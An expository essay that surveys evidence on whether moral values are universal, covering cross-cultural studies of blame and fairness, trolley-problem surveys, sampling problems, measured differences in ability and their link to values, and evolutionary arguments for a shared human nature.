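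Across all ten societies, intention or motive multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about five. For example, if 25% of listeners would call an accidental act bad (odds of one to three), about 63% would call the deliberate act bad (five to three). Intention or motive multiplied the odds by 20 for theft and by seven for poisoning, but by only 1.5 for the food taboo, an effect too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

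Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no reliable overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji, but with only about 32 people per society, this is weak evidence that no effect exists there. The statistical model also suggests that societies vary less than the paper's title implies. On the model's logarithmic scale, the average effect was 1.62, with a standard deviation across societies of 0.51. If the effects follow a bell curve, intention multiplies the odds by between *e*^1.11 and *e*^2.13, or roughly three to eight, in about two-thirds of societies. An estimate from ten societies is rough, but it suggests that intentions matter in most places, by very different amounts.

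People in every society studied accepted self-defence as an excuse for hitting someone. They also accepted necessity, such as hitting a person who is blocking the way to a bucket of water during a fire. People in Los Angeles blamed an attacker much less if he was insane or had made an honest mistake, but people on Yasawa blamed him just as much. No society excused an attacker for sincerely believing that hitting a weak person would toughen that person up.

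The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that the ratings are comparable. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (2016), he notes that the Yasawans gave much the same mild answers to all the stories about intention, and suggests that they may have thought it polite or proper to point to the middle of the scale. The theft story also involved strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know each other and, according to other fieldwork, find stealing from a tourist resort more acceptable than stealing from a fellow villager. Clark Barrett replied that differences in how people interpreted the stories could explain some or even all of the variation. Still, the same Yasawans clearly distinguished self-defence from an unprovoked blow, so they were not just pointing to the middle for every question.

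Fieldwork in Madagascar shows how people could seem to ignore intentions when they do not. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe even when the couple did not know they were related, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet the same people understand that the couple did not mean to do wrong. Astuti and Bloch argue that people who think about incest consider both who is to blame and what would become of society if such things happened. An outsider who asked only about the consequences would not learn how they assign blame. Western law also sometimes sets intention aside, as when it fines a driver who did not realise he was speeding.

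### Sharing money

Besides studying what people say about others in stories, researchers can use economic games to observe what people do when they have something to lose. In the late 1990s the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and a team of researchers ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. One player receives a sum of money, often worth a day's wages or more, and offers part of it to an anonymous second player. Both keep their shares if the second player accepts, but neither gets anything if he refuses. If both players cared only about money, the second would accept any offer, and the first, expecting this, would offer as little as possible.

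No society generally played this way, but average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga accepted almost every offer, while some Au and Gnau players in Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half the money. Henrich and his co-authors connect these refusals with local customs under which a large gift puts the receiver in debt. Offers were higher where people bought and sold more in markets and where their livelihood depended on working with people outside the family. Lamalera's whalers, for example, need large crews and have detailed rules for dividing a whale.

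These games usually involved no more than a few dozen pairs at each site, and a low offer is hard to interpret. A Machiguenga player may have considered 26% fair, or he may have considered it stingy but known that nobody would mind. Players also likened the games to familiar practices. When Orma herders in Kenya played a related game in which they contributed to a common pot, they recognised it as *harambee*, their practice of collecting money for projects such as schools, and gave generously. The games are therefore good evidence that people differ in how they treat an anonymous partner, but weaker evidence that they hold different principles of fairness.

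People doing the same task can also disagree about which principle of fairness to apply. In another comment on Curry and colleagues, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more work thought a split in proportion to work was fairer, while the other preferred equal shares.

### Self-driving cars and runaway trolleys

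In 2018 Edmond Awad and his colleagues published results from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed. They collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The people in danger varied in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether they were crossing legally, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. Visitors generally preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's, though this preference was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

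The results are not representative, despite the huge sample, because visitors chose to take part and many were young, educated men. The website also forced them to choose between the two sides. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people say in 2020 that a car should treat both sides the same, most did so for features such as sex and social status. Some of the preferences that appeared to differ between countries may therefore have been ones that people would rather not have acted on.

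The same website also offered the older trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone acts. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed 70,000 people's answers to three versions. On average across countries, 81% would divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one worker. Support fell to 72% when the side track looped back, so that the worker's body would stop the trolley, and to 51% when saving the five meant pushing a large man off a footbridge. The order of support was the same in all 42 countries. An earlier project found the same tendency in 19 countries, but no reliable difference between the first two versions in eight of them.

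Countries differed much more in how many people would sacrifice anyone at all. Americans were among the most willing in the West, and Chinese and Japanese respondents were among the least willing in Asia, so earlier studies that compared only these countries probably exaggerated the contrast between East and West. Willingness was higher where people can easily make new friends, with a correlation of .67 across 23 countries for the first version. Awad and colleagues suggest that someone who would sacrifice one person for five looks untrustworthy, and that this matters more where lost friends are hard to replace. This explanation is plausible but untested in most of those countries. They also estimate that a third of their sample were young, college-educated men, which may partly explain why about half of respondents would push the man.

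### One value, opposite verdicts

The two bodies of evidence are compatible because approving of a kind of act is only one part of having a moral rule about it. People also weigh the rule against other rules, recognise exceptions, and apply it to some people and not to others. Curry and colleagues recorded approval, Barrett and colleagues' stories mostly concerned exceptions, and the games and the trolley problem largely concerned how people weigh one rule against another.

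Suppose a district clerk can hire one person for a road crew. His cousin is competent and out of work, but a stranger who has applied is somewhat better at the job. In each of two societies, people praise both those who help their relatives and those who treat applicants impartially. People in the first society would call the clerk heartless if he turned away his cousin, while people in the second would call him corrupt if he hired him. An ethnographer would record approval of both values in both places, so the readers would find four favourable observations and no unfavourable ones. The codebook lists preferential treatment as an example of helping one's family and contrasts fairness with favouritism, so hiring the cousin would express one of the seven values and violate another.

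The two societies might agree about the exceptions. If the clerk paid the wages himself, the second society might not object to him hiring his cousin. If the cousin drank and would endanger the crew, the first society might stop insisting that the clerk hire him. They could agree about both cases and still disagree about the original one.

The societies would disagree more deeply if they differed about whom the rule covers. People in the first society might think that the clerk owes the stranger fairness but owes his cousin more. Then a much better or much needier stranger could still get the job. Or they might think that fairness applies only among people from the same district, so the stranger's skill and need would not matter. The cousin gets the job in the original case under either view, so an observer would have to vary the case to tell which view people held.

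Curry and colleagues found 18 other passages in the ethnographies in which two of the seven values clashed, and nine of them set family against group. They could not measure which value usually won, but their impression was that family came first in some societies and the group in others. Greek villagers in one of the ethnographies that Alfano and colleagues quote drew lots, because they doubted that anyone, even a brother, could be impartial where his own interests were involved. Thinkers in the same tradition can also disagree about such conflicts. David Wong, a philosopher who commented on the study of 60 societies, notes that Confucius defended the son who covers up his father's theft, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right when it conflicts with following his father.

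A society could rank the seven values in any of 5,040 orders and still pass Curry and colleagues' test. On Norenzayan and Heine's scale, approval of the seven behaviours can so far be called at most an existential universal, the weakest of the three kinds.

There is direct evidence that people limit whom their moral concern covers. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* tested whether people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies condemn a wrong less when it happened long ago or far away, or when local authorities approve of it. The results largely showed that they do, in all three cases. This agreement is awkward for a universalist, because the societies share a tendency to treat wrongs as less serious when they happen elsewhere.

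### Who takes part, and how many societies are independent?

Most research in moral psychology has studied people from societies that Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan labelled WEIRD in 2010: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They cited an estimate that 96% of the participants in studies in leading psychology journals came from countries with 12% of the world's population. Such narrow sampling can make a theory seem more universal than it is. Researchers had good reason to think that intention was central to moral judgement everywhere, but they had tested the idea mainly in the kind of society where Barrett and colleagues found that intention mattered most.

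Studying more countries only partly solves the problem of unrepresentative samples. *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization* includes a study of moral judgement in 41 cultures, but its 6,665 participants came from universities and were 22 years old on average. Schwartz and Bardi's student samples had the same weakness. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save more among a community of small farmers in Nicaragua, so researchers can't assume that people in small-scale societies hold the opposite views to Western students.

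Ethnographies cover people missed by studies that recruit through websites and universities, but they also have gaps. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a paper on beliefs about divine punishment, lists missing data, unrepresentative groups and outdated categories among the problems with databases of coded ethnography. The archive also describes each society as a whole, usually in an outsider's words, so it can hide disagreement between men and women or between chiefs and the people who had to obey them. Respect for superiors might look less universal if ethnographers had interviewed more servants.

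Societies are also not independent pieces of evidence, because neighbours borrow customs and related peoples inherit them. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. If ten societies learned a rule from the same missionaries, they are closer to one case than to ten. The 60 societies come from six regions, about ten from each. If the correlation between societies in the same region is .30, a standard formula for clustered samples gives 60/(1 + 9 × .30), so the sample would provide about as much evidence as 16 independent societies. If no society in the sample condemned a behaviour, 60 independent cases would rule out condemnation in more than about 5% of societies, but 16 would rule it out only in more than about 17%. The sample's designers tried to reduce this problem, but Curry and colleagues acknowledge that it remains.

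Whether societies borrowed a moral idea from one another matters more for some universalist claims than for others. If everyone alive condemned theft because traders and missionaries had spread the idea, the condemnation would still be universal. But it would be weak evidence that people arrive at the idea independently, or that societies nobody had reached would share it.

### How broad should a category be?

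Any category will fit every society if it is broad enough. Curry and colleagues count revenge as a form of reciprocity because it returns an injury for an injury. Of the 43 societies with evidence on reciprocity, none condemned it. But earlier ethnographic surveys they cite found that people prescribed revenge in only 48 of 80 societies, and considered vengeance by a whole kin group legitimate in 90 of 168. Reciprocity therefore looks nearly universal, even though societies split almost evenly on whether a dead man's relatives may avenge him as a group.

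Respect for property has the same difficulty. Curry and colleagues note that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and that in some of them people could own other people. A society that returned escaped slaves to their masters would count as respecting property, and so would one that punished slave-owners as kidnappers but respected their ownership of their houses. The two societies would agree that stealing a goat is wrong but disagree about slavery, a far more serious moral question.

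A category is informative if we can describe a society that would not fit it. "Helping relatives" is informative because a society that praised parents for abandoning their children would not fit it. "Cooperation" comes much closer to fitting every society, and Wong suspects that it is too vague to determine which arrangements suit a given society best.

Societies sometimes still agree when acts are described more specifically. In 1976 the criminologist Graeme Newman published a survey of attitudes to particular offences in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia. Curry and colleagues report that he found a general consensus about how far people should tolerate each act, how much punishment it deserved and which acts were worse. All six countries had states, courts and written criminal codes, so the survey doesn't show whether people in societies without them would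 rank the same offences in the same order.

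## How much do people differ in ability, and does ability affect what they value?

Some moral disagreements may come from differences in ability. If two neighbours disagree about whether to blame a boy for breaking a window, they may have different values, or one may be worse at working out what he meant to do. Ability also matters to whom a value protects, since some philosophers base people's moral status on what they can do.

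Five abilities matter most to these arguments. People use general reasoning to notice that their beliefs conflict or that a plan will not work, and moral reasoning to decide which considerations bear on a moral problem. Empathy includes both the skill of recognising what others feel and the tendency to feel something in response. Self-control helps people act on their values when they would rather not. Planning a life means choosing long-term goals and adjusting them as circumstances change. Researchers have measured general reasoning far better than the ability to plan a life.

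### Reading, arithmetic and problem solving

In 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and regions. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives their results on scales from 0 to 500. Across the participating OECD members, literacy scores averaged 260, with a standard deviation of 55. About 9% of adults could understand single sentences, and usually short, simple paragraphs, but little more. About 12% reached the top two levels, where people can follow long, dense texts and weigh the evidence in them.

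The problem-solving test comes closest to measuring the ability to plan. About 8% of adults could solve only very simple problems, which typically take one step, while 5% could work towards complex goals in several steps and adapt to unexpected changes. But someone who does well on short exercises like these may still plan a career or a marriage badly.

The table shows some average gaps in literacy. Dividing each gap by 55 converts it into standard deviations.

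| Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Gap in points | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in Finland | Adults in Chile | 78 | 1.4 |
| Adults with a college or university education | Adults who did not finish secondary school | 76 | 1.4 |
| Adults with a college- or university-educated parent | Adults whose parents did not finish secondary school | 50 | 0.9 |
| Native-born adults with native-born parents | Foreign-born adults with foreign-born parents | 44 | 0.8 |
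| Women | Men | 3 | 0.05 |

Finland had the highest average literacy score and Chile the lowest, but the gap between them is not much more than half the 140-point gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles within a typical country. If we weight all 31 countries equally and assume a standard deviation of 55 points within each, the published averages imply that about 9% of the variation in literacy is between countries. Falk and colleagues found the same share for willingness to take risks. A worldwide survey would probably find a larger share for literacy, because most of the countries surveyed are rich and have had near-universal schooling for generations.

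Men and women have similar average scores. Men outscored women by 10 points in numeracy (0.17 standard deviations) and by 2 points in problem solving.

Schooling makes a large difference to reading skill, but people with the same qualification differ in skill from country to country. Finns who had only finished secondary school read better on average than university-educated adults in 19 of the 31 countries. The reading gap between the most and least educated adults also has other causes. OECD researchers found that adjusting for age, sex, immigrant background, home language and parents' education reduced the gap from 89 points to 51 in Finland, but only from 61 to 59 in Estonia. Even the adjusted figures overstate the effect of schooling if children who already read well tend to stay in school longer.

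Adults aged 55 to 65 had the lowest average scores in most countries. Some of this may be due to ageing, but older people also had less schooling. Between 2000 and 2021, the share of 25- to 34-year-olds with a degree or similar qualification rose from 27% to 48%. A survey taken in a single year cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of being born earlier.

Adult literacy and numeracy scores have changed little or declined in most countries over the past decade. According to International Education News' *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need?* (2024), only Finland and Denmark improved in literacy, while eight countries improved in numeracy. DevelopmentAid's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* reports that in most countries the weakest tenth of readers got worse and the strongest tenth got better, so the gap in reading ability within those countries has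 widened.

In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined intelligence test results from almost four million people in 31 countries, and found that scores rose by an average of nearly three IQ points per decade between 1909 and 2013. Since IQ has a standard deviation of 15, that is almost two standard deviations over a century. In some countries scores have since fallen. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported in 2018 that among Norwegian conscripts, both the rise and the later fall appeared between brothers in the same families. Changes in which families had children therefore cannot explain the trend, and the cause is probably environmental.

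### Moral reasoning

The Defining Issues Test, developed in the 1970s, is the most widely used test of moral reasoning. In one story, a father considers stealing food for his starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it. Respondents decide what he should do, then rate a list of considerations and pick the most important. The test supplies the list because its developers doubt that people can reliably describe their own thinking, according to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*. The score depends on how much weight respondents give to principles that could justify laws and customs, rather than to personal interests or keeping existing rules. *Alchemy and the DIT* explains that the original scale ran from 0 to 95.

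People's scores on this test vary widely. In older norms, averages ranged from about 20 among young teenagers to about 65 among doctoral students of moral philosophy and political science. *Moral reasoning development* (2024) gives newer norms from 73,740 people, with an average age of 23, who took the revised test between 2011 and 2020. Scores generally rose with education, though not at every step. Women gave more weight to principles than men at every level of education and at every age.

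These scores may not measure ability alone. Thoma and Bebeau, two of the psychologists who revised the test, defend it by pointing out that scores predict people's views on abortion, religion in schools, gay rights and women's roles. But a test that partly measured political values would predict those views too. In 1983 Nicholas Emler and his colleagues asked conservative students to answer as a radical would, and their scores went up. The students evidently understood the principled arguments but had not considered them the most important. A devout woman who thinks hard about a dilemma and decides to follow scripture could also get a low score. So it would be circular to use this test alone to show that better moral reasoners hold different values.

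### Empathy and self-control

Empathy includes at least two things, recognising what other people feel and caring about it. A con man may be very good at recognising fear or loneliness in other people without feeling any concern for them. In a study published in 2022, David Greenberg and colleagues tested how well people recognise emotions by asking over 300,000 people in 57 countries to judge what someone was thinking or feeling from a photograph of the eyes. Women scored higher on average in 36 countries, and the sexes did about equally well in the other 21.

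Psychopathy is the best-known example of an extreme lack of emotional empathy. Its typical features include shallow emotions, lack of remorse and an inability to love. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics, and estimated that 4.5% of adults have psychopathy. The estimate was only 1.2% when based on the standard instrument, the revised Psychopathy Checklist. For this checklist, an interviewer who has also read the person's records rates 20 items, and most researchers count a total of at least 30 out of 40 as psychopathy. Rates were higher among men than women, and higher in samples from businesses and other organisations than in samples of students or the general public.

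Estimates for some groups go much higher. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* mentions one of 21%. Estimates vary partly because researchers disagree about what to count. Robert Hare developed the checklist with prisoners, so it gives weight to criminal behaviour, but the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose work influenced him, thought that a psychopath need not be a criminal. Sanz-García and colleagues also conclude that the evidence favours treating psychopathy as an extreme form of ordinary personality traits. If so, the percentage of psychopaths depends on where one draws the line, just as the percentage of tall people does. All the samples in their analysis came from seven Western countries, so the same rates may not hold worldwide.

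Self-control also varies by degrees. Terrie Moffitt and her colleagues followed about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Parents, teachers and others rated their self-control in childhood. By age 32, 43% of people in the lowest fifth for self-control had a criminal conviction, compared with 13% in the highest fifth. The middle groups fell in between.

Someone with poor self-control may value honesty as much as his neighbour does but give in to temptation more often. A researcher who inferred their values from their behaviour could mistake this difference in ability for a difference in values.

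### Severe intellectual disability

Skills surveys provide little information about the people with the least ability, who often cannot take part. Doctors diagnose intellectual disability when someone has both low measured intelligence and serious difficulty with everyday tasks, starting in childhood. *Prevalence of intellectual disability* (Maulik, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2011) combined 52 studies and estimated that about 10 people in 1,000 have some degree of it.

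Estimates for mild intellectual disability are unreliable. The National Academies' *Mental Disorders and Disabilities Among Low-Income Children* (2015) gives a range from 2 to more than 30 children per 1,000, with the highest risk among poor children. Estimates for children who have IQs below 50 and struggle with everyday tasks agree much more closely, at 2.5 to 5 per 1,000 in developed countries.

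Severe intellectual disability usually means an IQ between 20 and 34, and profound intellectual disability an IQ below 20, as in *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*. In *Avoidable mortality, clinical outcomes and determinants of premature death*, Yu, Sheehan and colleagues (2026) estimate that these two groups make up about 5% of people with intellectual disability, who are 1% to 3% of the population. The two groups therefore include between 5 and 15 of every 10,000 people. In England, where an estimated 1.3 million people have an intellectual disability, they include about 65,000 people.

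If IQ followed a bell curve exactly, about 0.4 in every 1,000 children would score below 50, but researchers find roughly six to twelve times as many. Much of the excess comes from chromosomal conditions, brain damage and other causes with large effects. Yu and colleagues note that people with severe or profound intellectual disability more often have an identifiable genetic or physical cause than people with mild disability. Better schools and less poverty could therefore reduce mild disability considerably and still leave many people who will never be able to reason or plan as most adults do.

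### Do genes explain gaps between populations?

The most disputed claim about group averages concerns ancestry. For much of the twentieth century, white Americans scored about 15 points, or one standard deviation, higher than Black Americans on IQ tests. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that genetic differences were probably an important cause of this gap, partly because IQ was highly heritable among people of the same race.

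Lewontin replied to Jensen with the example of seed planted in two soils. The soil caused the whole gap in height between the two plots, even though heritability within each was 100%. If the soils had instead been equally good and the seed had come from two different bags, one with taller varieties, heritability within each plot would still be 100% and the gap could be just as large, but genes would explain all of it.

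A gardener who knew only the plants' heights and the heritability of height within each plot could not tell these cases apart. She would have to grow both kinds of seed in the same soil. Researchers cannot do this with people, because they cannot assign children at random to be Black or white in a society that treats the two differently.

Jensen's argument was stronger than Lewontin's example suggests. If heritability within each group is 60%, environmental differences account for the other 40% of the variance in IQ, so a difference of one standard deviation in environment changes IQ by √0.4, or about 0.63, standard deviations. For the environment alone to produce a gap of one standard deviation in IQ, the groups' average environments would have to differ by 1/0.63, or about 1.6, standard deviations. Jensen doubted that they differed that much in ways that affect IQ.

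The rise in IQ scores undermines this argument. James Flynn found that Dutch conscripts tested in 1982 outscored those tested in 1952 by about 20 points, more than the gap Jensen wanted to explain. Genes could not have changed nearly enough in thirty years, so an environmental change must have produced a gap of over one standard deviation in a highly heritable trait. This shows that the environment could explain the gap between Black and white Americans, though the causes of the two gaps may differ.

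Other evidence counts against a large genetic contribution. After the Second World War, the psychologist Klaus Eyferth tested the IQs of children of German women and American soldiers. Those with Black fathers averaged 96.5 and those with white fathers 97.2. William Dickens and Flynn estimated in 2006 that Black Americans had gained four to seven IQ points on white Americans since 1972, although Jensen disputed their choice of tests. The National Academies report that poverty accounts for some of the difference between racial groups in rates of diagnosed intellectual disability, and that biased tests and diagnoses also contribute.

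None of this evidence is conclusive. Eyferth knew little about the fathers, who may not have been typical of their groups. Defenders of the genetic explanation cite a Minnesota study in which white adoptees scored higher as teenagers than Black adoptees raised in similar homes, but the Black children had joined their families later and had different early lives. Comparing people's DNA has not settled the matter either. Researchers can add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict test scores, but they identified most of those variants by studying people of European ancestry, and the predictions work much less well in other groups. The predictions also reflect some effects of upbringing. So scientists don't know exactly how much each environmental cause contributes, or whether genes contribute a little in either direction. But the known facts don't require a genetic explanation,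 and the argument from heritability within groups fails.

### Averages, extremes and types

A difference between group averages is a poor guide to individuals, even when its cause is known. If two groups differ by half a standard deviation on a test, a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other only 64% of the time. A teacher who has a pupil's own results learns little more from the average of the pupil's group.

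The gap matters more at the extremes. Suppose a college admits only people who score above a cut-off that is two standard deviations above the lower group's average and 1.5 above the higher group's. Then 2.3% of the lower group and 6.7% of the higher group pass. If the groups are the same size, about three-quarters of the students come from the higher group, though 93% of that group fail. If the college raises its cut-off by another standard deviation, the pass rates fall to 0.14% and 0.62%, and the ratio between them rises from about three to nearly five.

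These figures assume bell curves, which real scores do not follow exactly. A bell curve with the average and spread of the literacy scores would put about 6% of adults below the lowest cut-off and nearly 2% in the highest level, but the survey found 8.9% and 1.1%. Calculations about the extremes are therefore much less reliable than those about the middle of the range.

Another mistake is to treat an average as a type of person. In *Human Cognitive Diversity*, Brigandt (2025) argues that scientific descriptions of cognitive differences affect how society treats people. His main example is the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, who writes of a "female brain" suited to empathy and a "male brain" suited to understanding systems. Baron-Cohen says he means averages and that not every woman has a female brain. Brigandt replies that such language still makes the average seem more real than the people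 it summarises. A woman who is better at engineering than at comforting people then looks like an exception to women's nature.

Researchers who look only for differences between groups may also never report how widely women differ from one another, and journals are less likely to publish a study that finds no difference between the sexes. Brigandt recommends measuring many traits at once and recording which combinations people have. He cites the neuroscientist Daphna Joel, who argues that most people have some traits that are more common in women and others that are more common in men. Her critics answer that one can still guess a person's sex fairly reliably from enough traits taken together. Both could be right, because a combination of traits may reveal someone's sex even if hardly anyone has every trait typical of that sex.

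Studies of culture contain the same mistake. Brigandt mentions papers on "the Chinese self" and on Chinese participants' "collectivistic brains", which suggest that everyone in China thinks alike.

Brigandt also objects to calling mental traits innate. People use the word for a trait that everyone has, for one that evolved by natural selection, and for one that develops in the same way whatever the environment, and they often assume that a trait with one of these properties has the others. But natural selection can favour traits that develop differently in different environments. Some water fleas grow a protective helmet only when the water contains chemicals from predators. So evidence that a human ability evolved would not rule out an effect of upbringing.

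These criticisms are not a reason to stop measuring averages, as long as researchers also report the spread. Without averages, nobody would know that the children of poorly educated parents tend to read less well as adults, and governments could not tell whether the gap was closing. Brigandt also says that scientists no longer regard research into cognitive differences between races as reputable. But the case against the genetic explanation has to rest on evidence like Flynn's and Eyferth's, not on the reputation of the research.

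### Does ability affect values?

People who score higher on tests of cognitive ability tend to have somewhat less right-wing social attitudes. In 2015 Emma Onraet and colleagues combined 67 studies of about 84,000 people and found a correlation of −.20 between cognitive ability and right-wing attitudes, which included authoritarianism and respect for convention. With a correlation this size, about 56% of people with above-average ability would score below average on right-wing attitudes, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. On economic policy, people with higher ability are, if anything, slightly more conservative.

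In their global survey, Falk and colleagues also found that people who rated themselves as better at maths were more patient, more willing to take risks, and more inclined to trust others and give to good causes. But self-rated ability is a rough measure, and confident people may rate themselves highly on both maths and generosity.

Comparing siblings gives better evidence about causes because it removes many differences between families. In 2024 Tobias Edwards and colleagues studied more than 300 American families and found that siblings with higher IQs tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian than their brothers and sisters. This suggests that ability has some effect on social values, but it doesn't show that the more liberal siblings reasoned their way to the truth. They may have spent longer at university or learned more quickly which opinions educated Americans respect.

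Even if the whole association were causal, making everyone equally able would remove about 4% of the variance in these attitudes and reduce their standard deviation by only 2%. So differences in ability are not the main reason people disagree about authority and tradition.

Schooling has a similar association with values. In European surveys that used Schwartz's questionnaire, people with more education cared more about self-direction and less about tradition, conformity and security, with correlations of around .2. Schooling probably causes some of this difference. Daniel Hungerman reported in 2014 that when Canadian provinces forced some pupils to stay longer by raising the school-leaving age, each extra year of schooling made them about four percentage points less likely to identify with any religion as adults.

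Studies of whether education changes attitudes to immigrants give mixed results. Charlotte Cavaillé and John Marshall found in 2019 that reforms requiring pupils to stay in school longer made people in five Western European countries less hostile to immigration. But Bram Lancee and Oriane Sarrasin followed young people through their education in Switzerland and found that their attitudes hardly changed, which suggests that more tolerant pupils were already more likely to stay in education. The results may differ because the reforms affected people who would have left school early, whereas much of the Swiss evidence concerned later education.

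Schooling can also change values without improving anyone's reasoning. Davide Cantoni and colleagues studied a new politics curriculum that Chinese provinces introduced at different times. They reported in 2017 that students who used the new textbooks trusted government officials more and were more sceptical of free markets. A government that taught the opposite might have moved its students the other way. So the effects of education on values are weak evidence about what people would value if they thought more clearly.

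Empathy predicts values more strongly than intelligence does. In 2016 Björn Persson and Petri Kajonius found that emotional empathy accounted for up to 18% of the variation in altruistic values, beyond what broad personality traits explained. Skill at understanding other people's perspectives added little. But the participants reported both their empathy and their values in questionnaires. Someone who says he feels sorry for people in trouble has nearly said that he cares about their welfare. The two questionnaires therefore partly measure the same thing, so the result is not good evidence that empathy causes altruistic values.

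On the whole, psychopaths do not judge right and wrong very differently from other people, which suggests that empathy does not have a large effect on moral beliefs. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues found correlations of only .16 between psychopathy and unusual moral decisions and .10 between psychopathy and poorer moral reasoning. In an earlier experiment, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 109 prisoners which acts would still be wrong if no rule or law forbade them. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores did about as well as the others.

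Whether psychopaths are a counterexample to a universal value therefore depends on what counts as accepting one. A psychopath who agrees that cruelty is wrong but does not care accepts the value in that he makes the usual judgement. He does not hold it in Schwartz's sense, because it does not guide what he does.

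## Does a shared human nature give people shared values?

Many universalists expect people to share values because they share a nature. All human beings belong to one species, and a largely common evolutionary history shaped their minds. If their minds work in the same way, a Hadza hunter and a Californian student might care about the same things and differ mainly in their circumstances. Universalists who reason this way infer first that people whose minds work alike have common values, and then that these values bind everyone. Biologists have argued mostly about the premise that human minds work in the same way.

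### Why complex designs are nearly universal

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) make the best-known biological argument for a common human mind in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. They helped to found evolutionary psychology, which treats mental abilities as solutions to problems that human ancestors faced.

1. Abilities such as seeing, finding a mate and cooperating depend on complex mechanisms, whose many parts have to fit together.
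2. Building such a mechanism takes many genes.
3. Sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents at random, so it breaks up combinations of genes in every generation.
4. If the necessary genes varied much from person to person, hardly anyone would inherit the full set.
5. So the genes for any complex mechanism that works must be nearly universal, and nearly everyone has the same basic design.
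6. Inherited psychological differences are therefore mostly differences of degree within that design.

Human bodies share a basic design but vary in detail. All stomachs, for example, have the same basic structure and connect to the same organs, though no two have exactly the same size, shape or acidity. Tooby and Cosmides see no reason why evolution should have produced a different pattern in minds.

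*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates the fourth step with numbers. Suppose a mechanism needs six genes, and one person in ten has each of them, independently of the others. The chance that someone has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. That person's children would probably lack the mechanism. If the other parent is a typical member of the population and the child takes each gene from either parent at random, the child has a 55% chance of getting each gene and a 0.55⁶ chance, or about one in 36, of getting all six. Genes that are useful only as a full set would therefore hardly ever benefit anyone, and selection could not spread them.

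Complex mechanisms can still evolve if they grow one gene at a time. A gene that is useful by itself spreads until almost everyone has it. A second gene that improves on the first then benefits almost everyone who inherits it, so it spreads too. Once each of the six genes has reached 99% of people, 94% of people have the whole set.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the second gene can start spreading before the first is common. If 20% of people have the first gene, the second is useful to a fifth of those who inherit it, and it can spread slowly as long as it doesn't harm the rest. This is correct, but it changes the speed of the process more than its outcome. Both genes keep spreading until nearly everyone has them, unless something interrupts selection.

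Yudkowsky allows one exception to psychological unity, the difference between the sexes, since neither sex can drive out the other. Tooby and Cosmides explain how two complex designs can coexist. Men and women carry nearly all the same genes, and a small genetic difference switches development towards one design or the other. Other inherited switches could exist in principle, but Tooby and Cosmides rule out a type of person whose design needs a whole suite of genes that other people lack.

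They overstate this by calling it impossible in principle. In 2016 two teams of geneticists reported on the ruff, a wading bird with three kinds of male. Most defend territories, some with paler plumage share those territories, and a few look like females and mate by stealth. The difference depends on a stretch of chromosome containing about a hundred genes. At some point this stretch flipped round, and it now passes from parent to offspring almost as a single block, so recombination can't scatter its genes. People have flipped stretches of chromosome too, and researchers have found statistical links between a few of these and traits such as neuroticism, but the effects are tiny. Nobody has found anything like the three kinds of ruff in people.

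People differ at many genes, which may seem at odds with a uniform basic design. Tooby and Cosmides attribute much of this variation to disease. Bacteria and viruses breed far faster than people do, so they quickly adapt to whichever proteins are common, which gives people with rare proteins an advantage. Tooby and Cosmides compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. The occupants would notice little difference, but termites from the wooden house could not eat the other two. This explanation has good evidence behind it for immune system genes. Most geneticists attribute the bulk of the remaining variation to mutation and chance, but the argument for a uniform design does not depend on which explanation is right.

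The evidence that people share psychological machinery is strongest for basic capacities such as language, memory and fear. Some of Yudkowsky's other examples have weaker support. He writes that people in every known culture show joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise with the same facial expressions. In 2016 Carlos Crivelli and his colleagues showed photographs of faces to people in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea. The islanders tended to read the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call frightened as angry or threatening. This finding challenges Yudkowsky's claim about facial expressions, though the islanders presumably feel fear like everyone else.

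### The same mechanism with different settings

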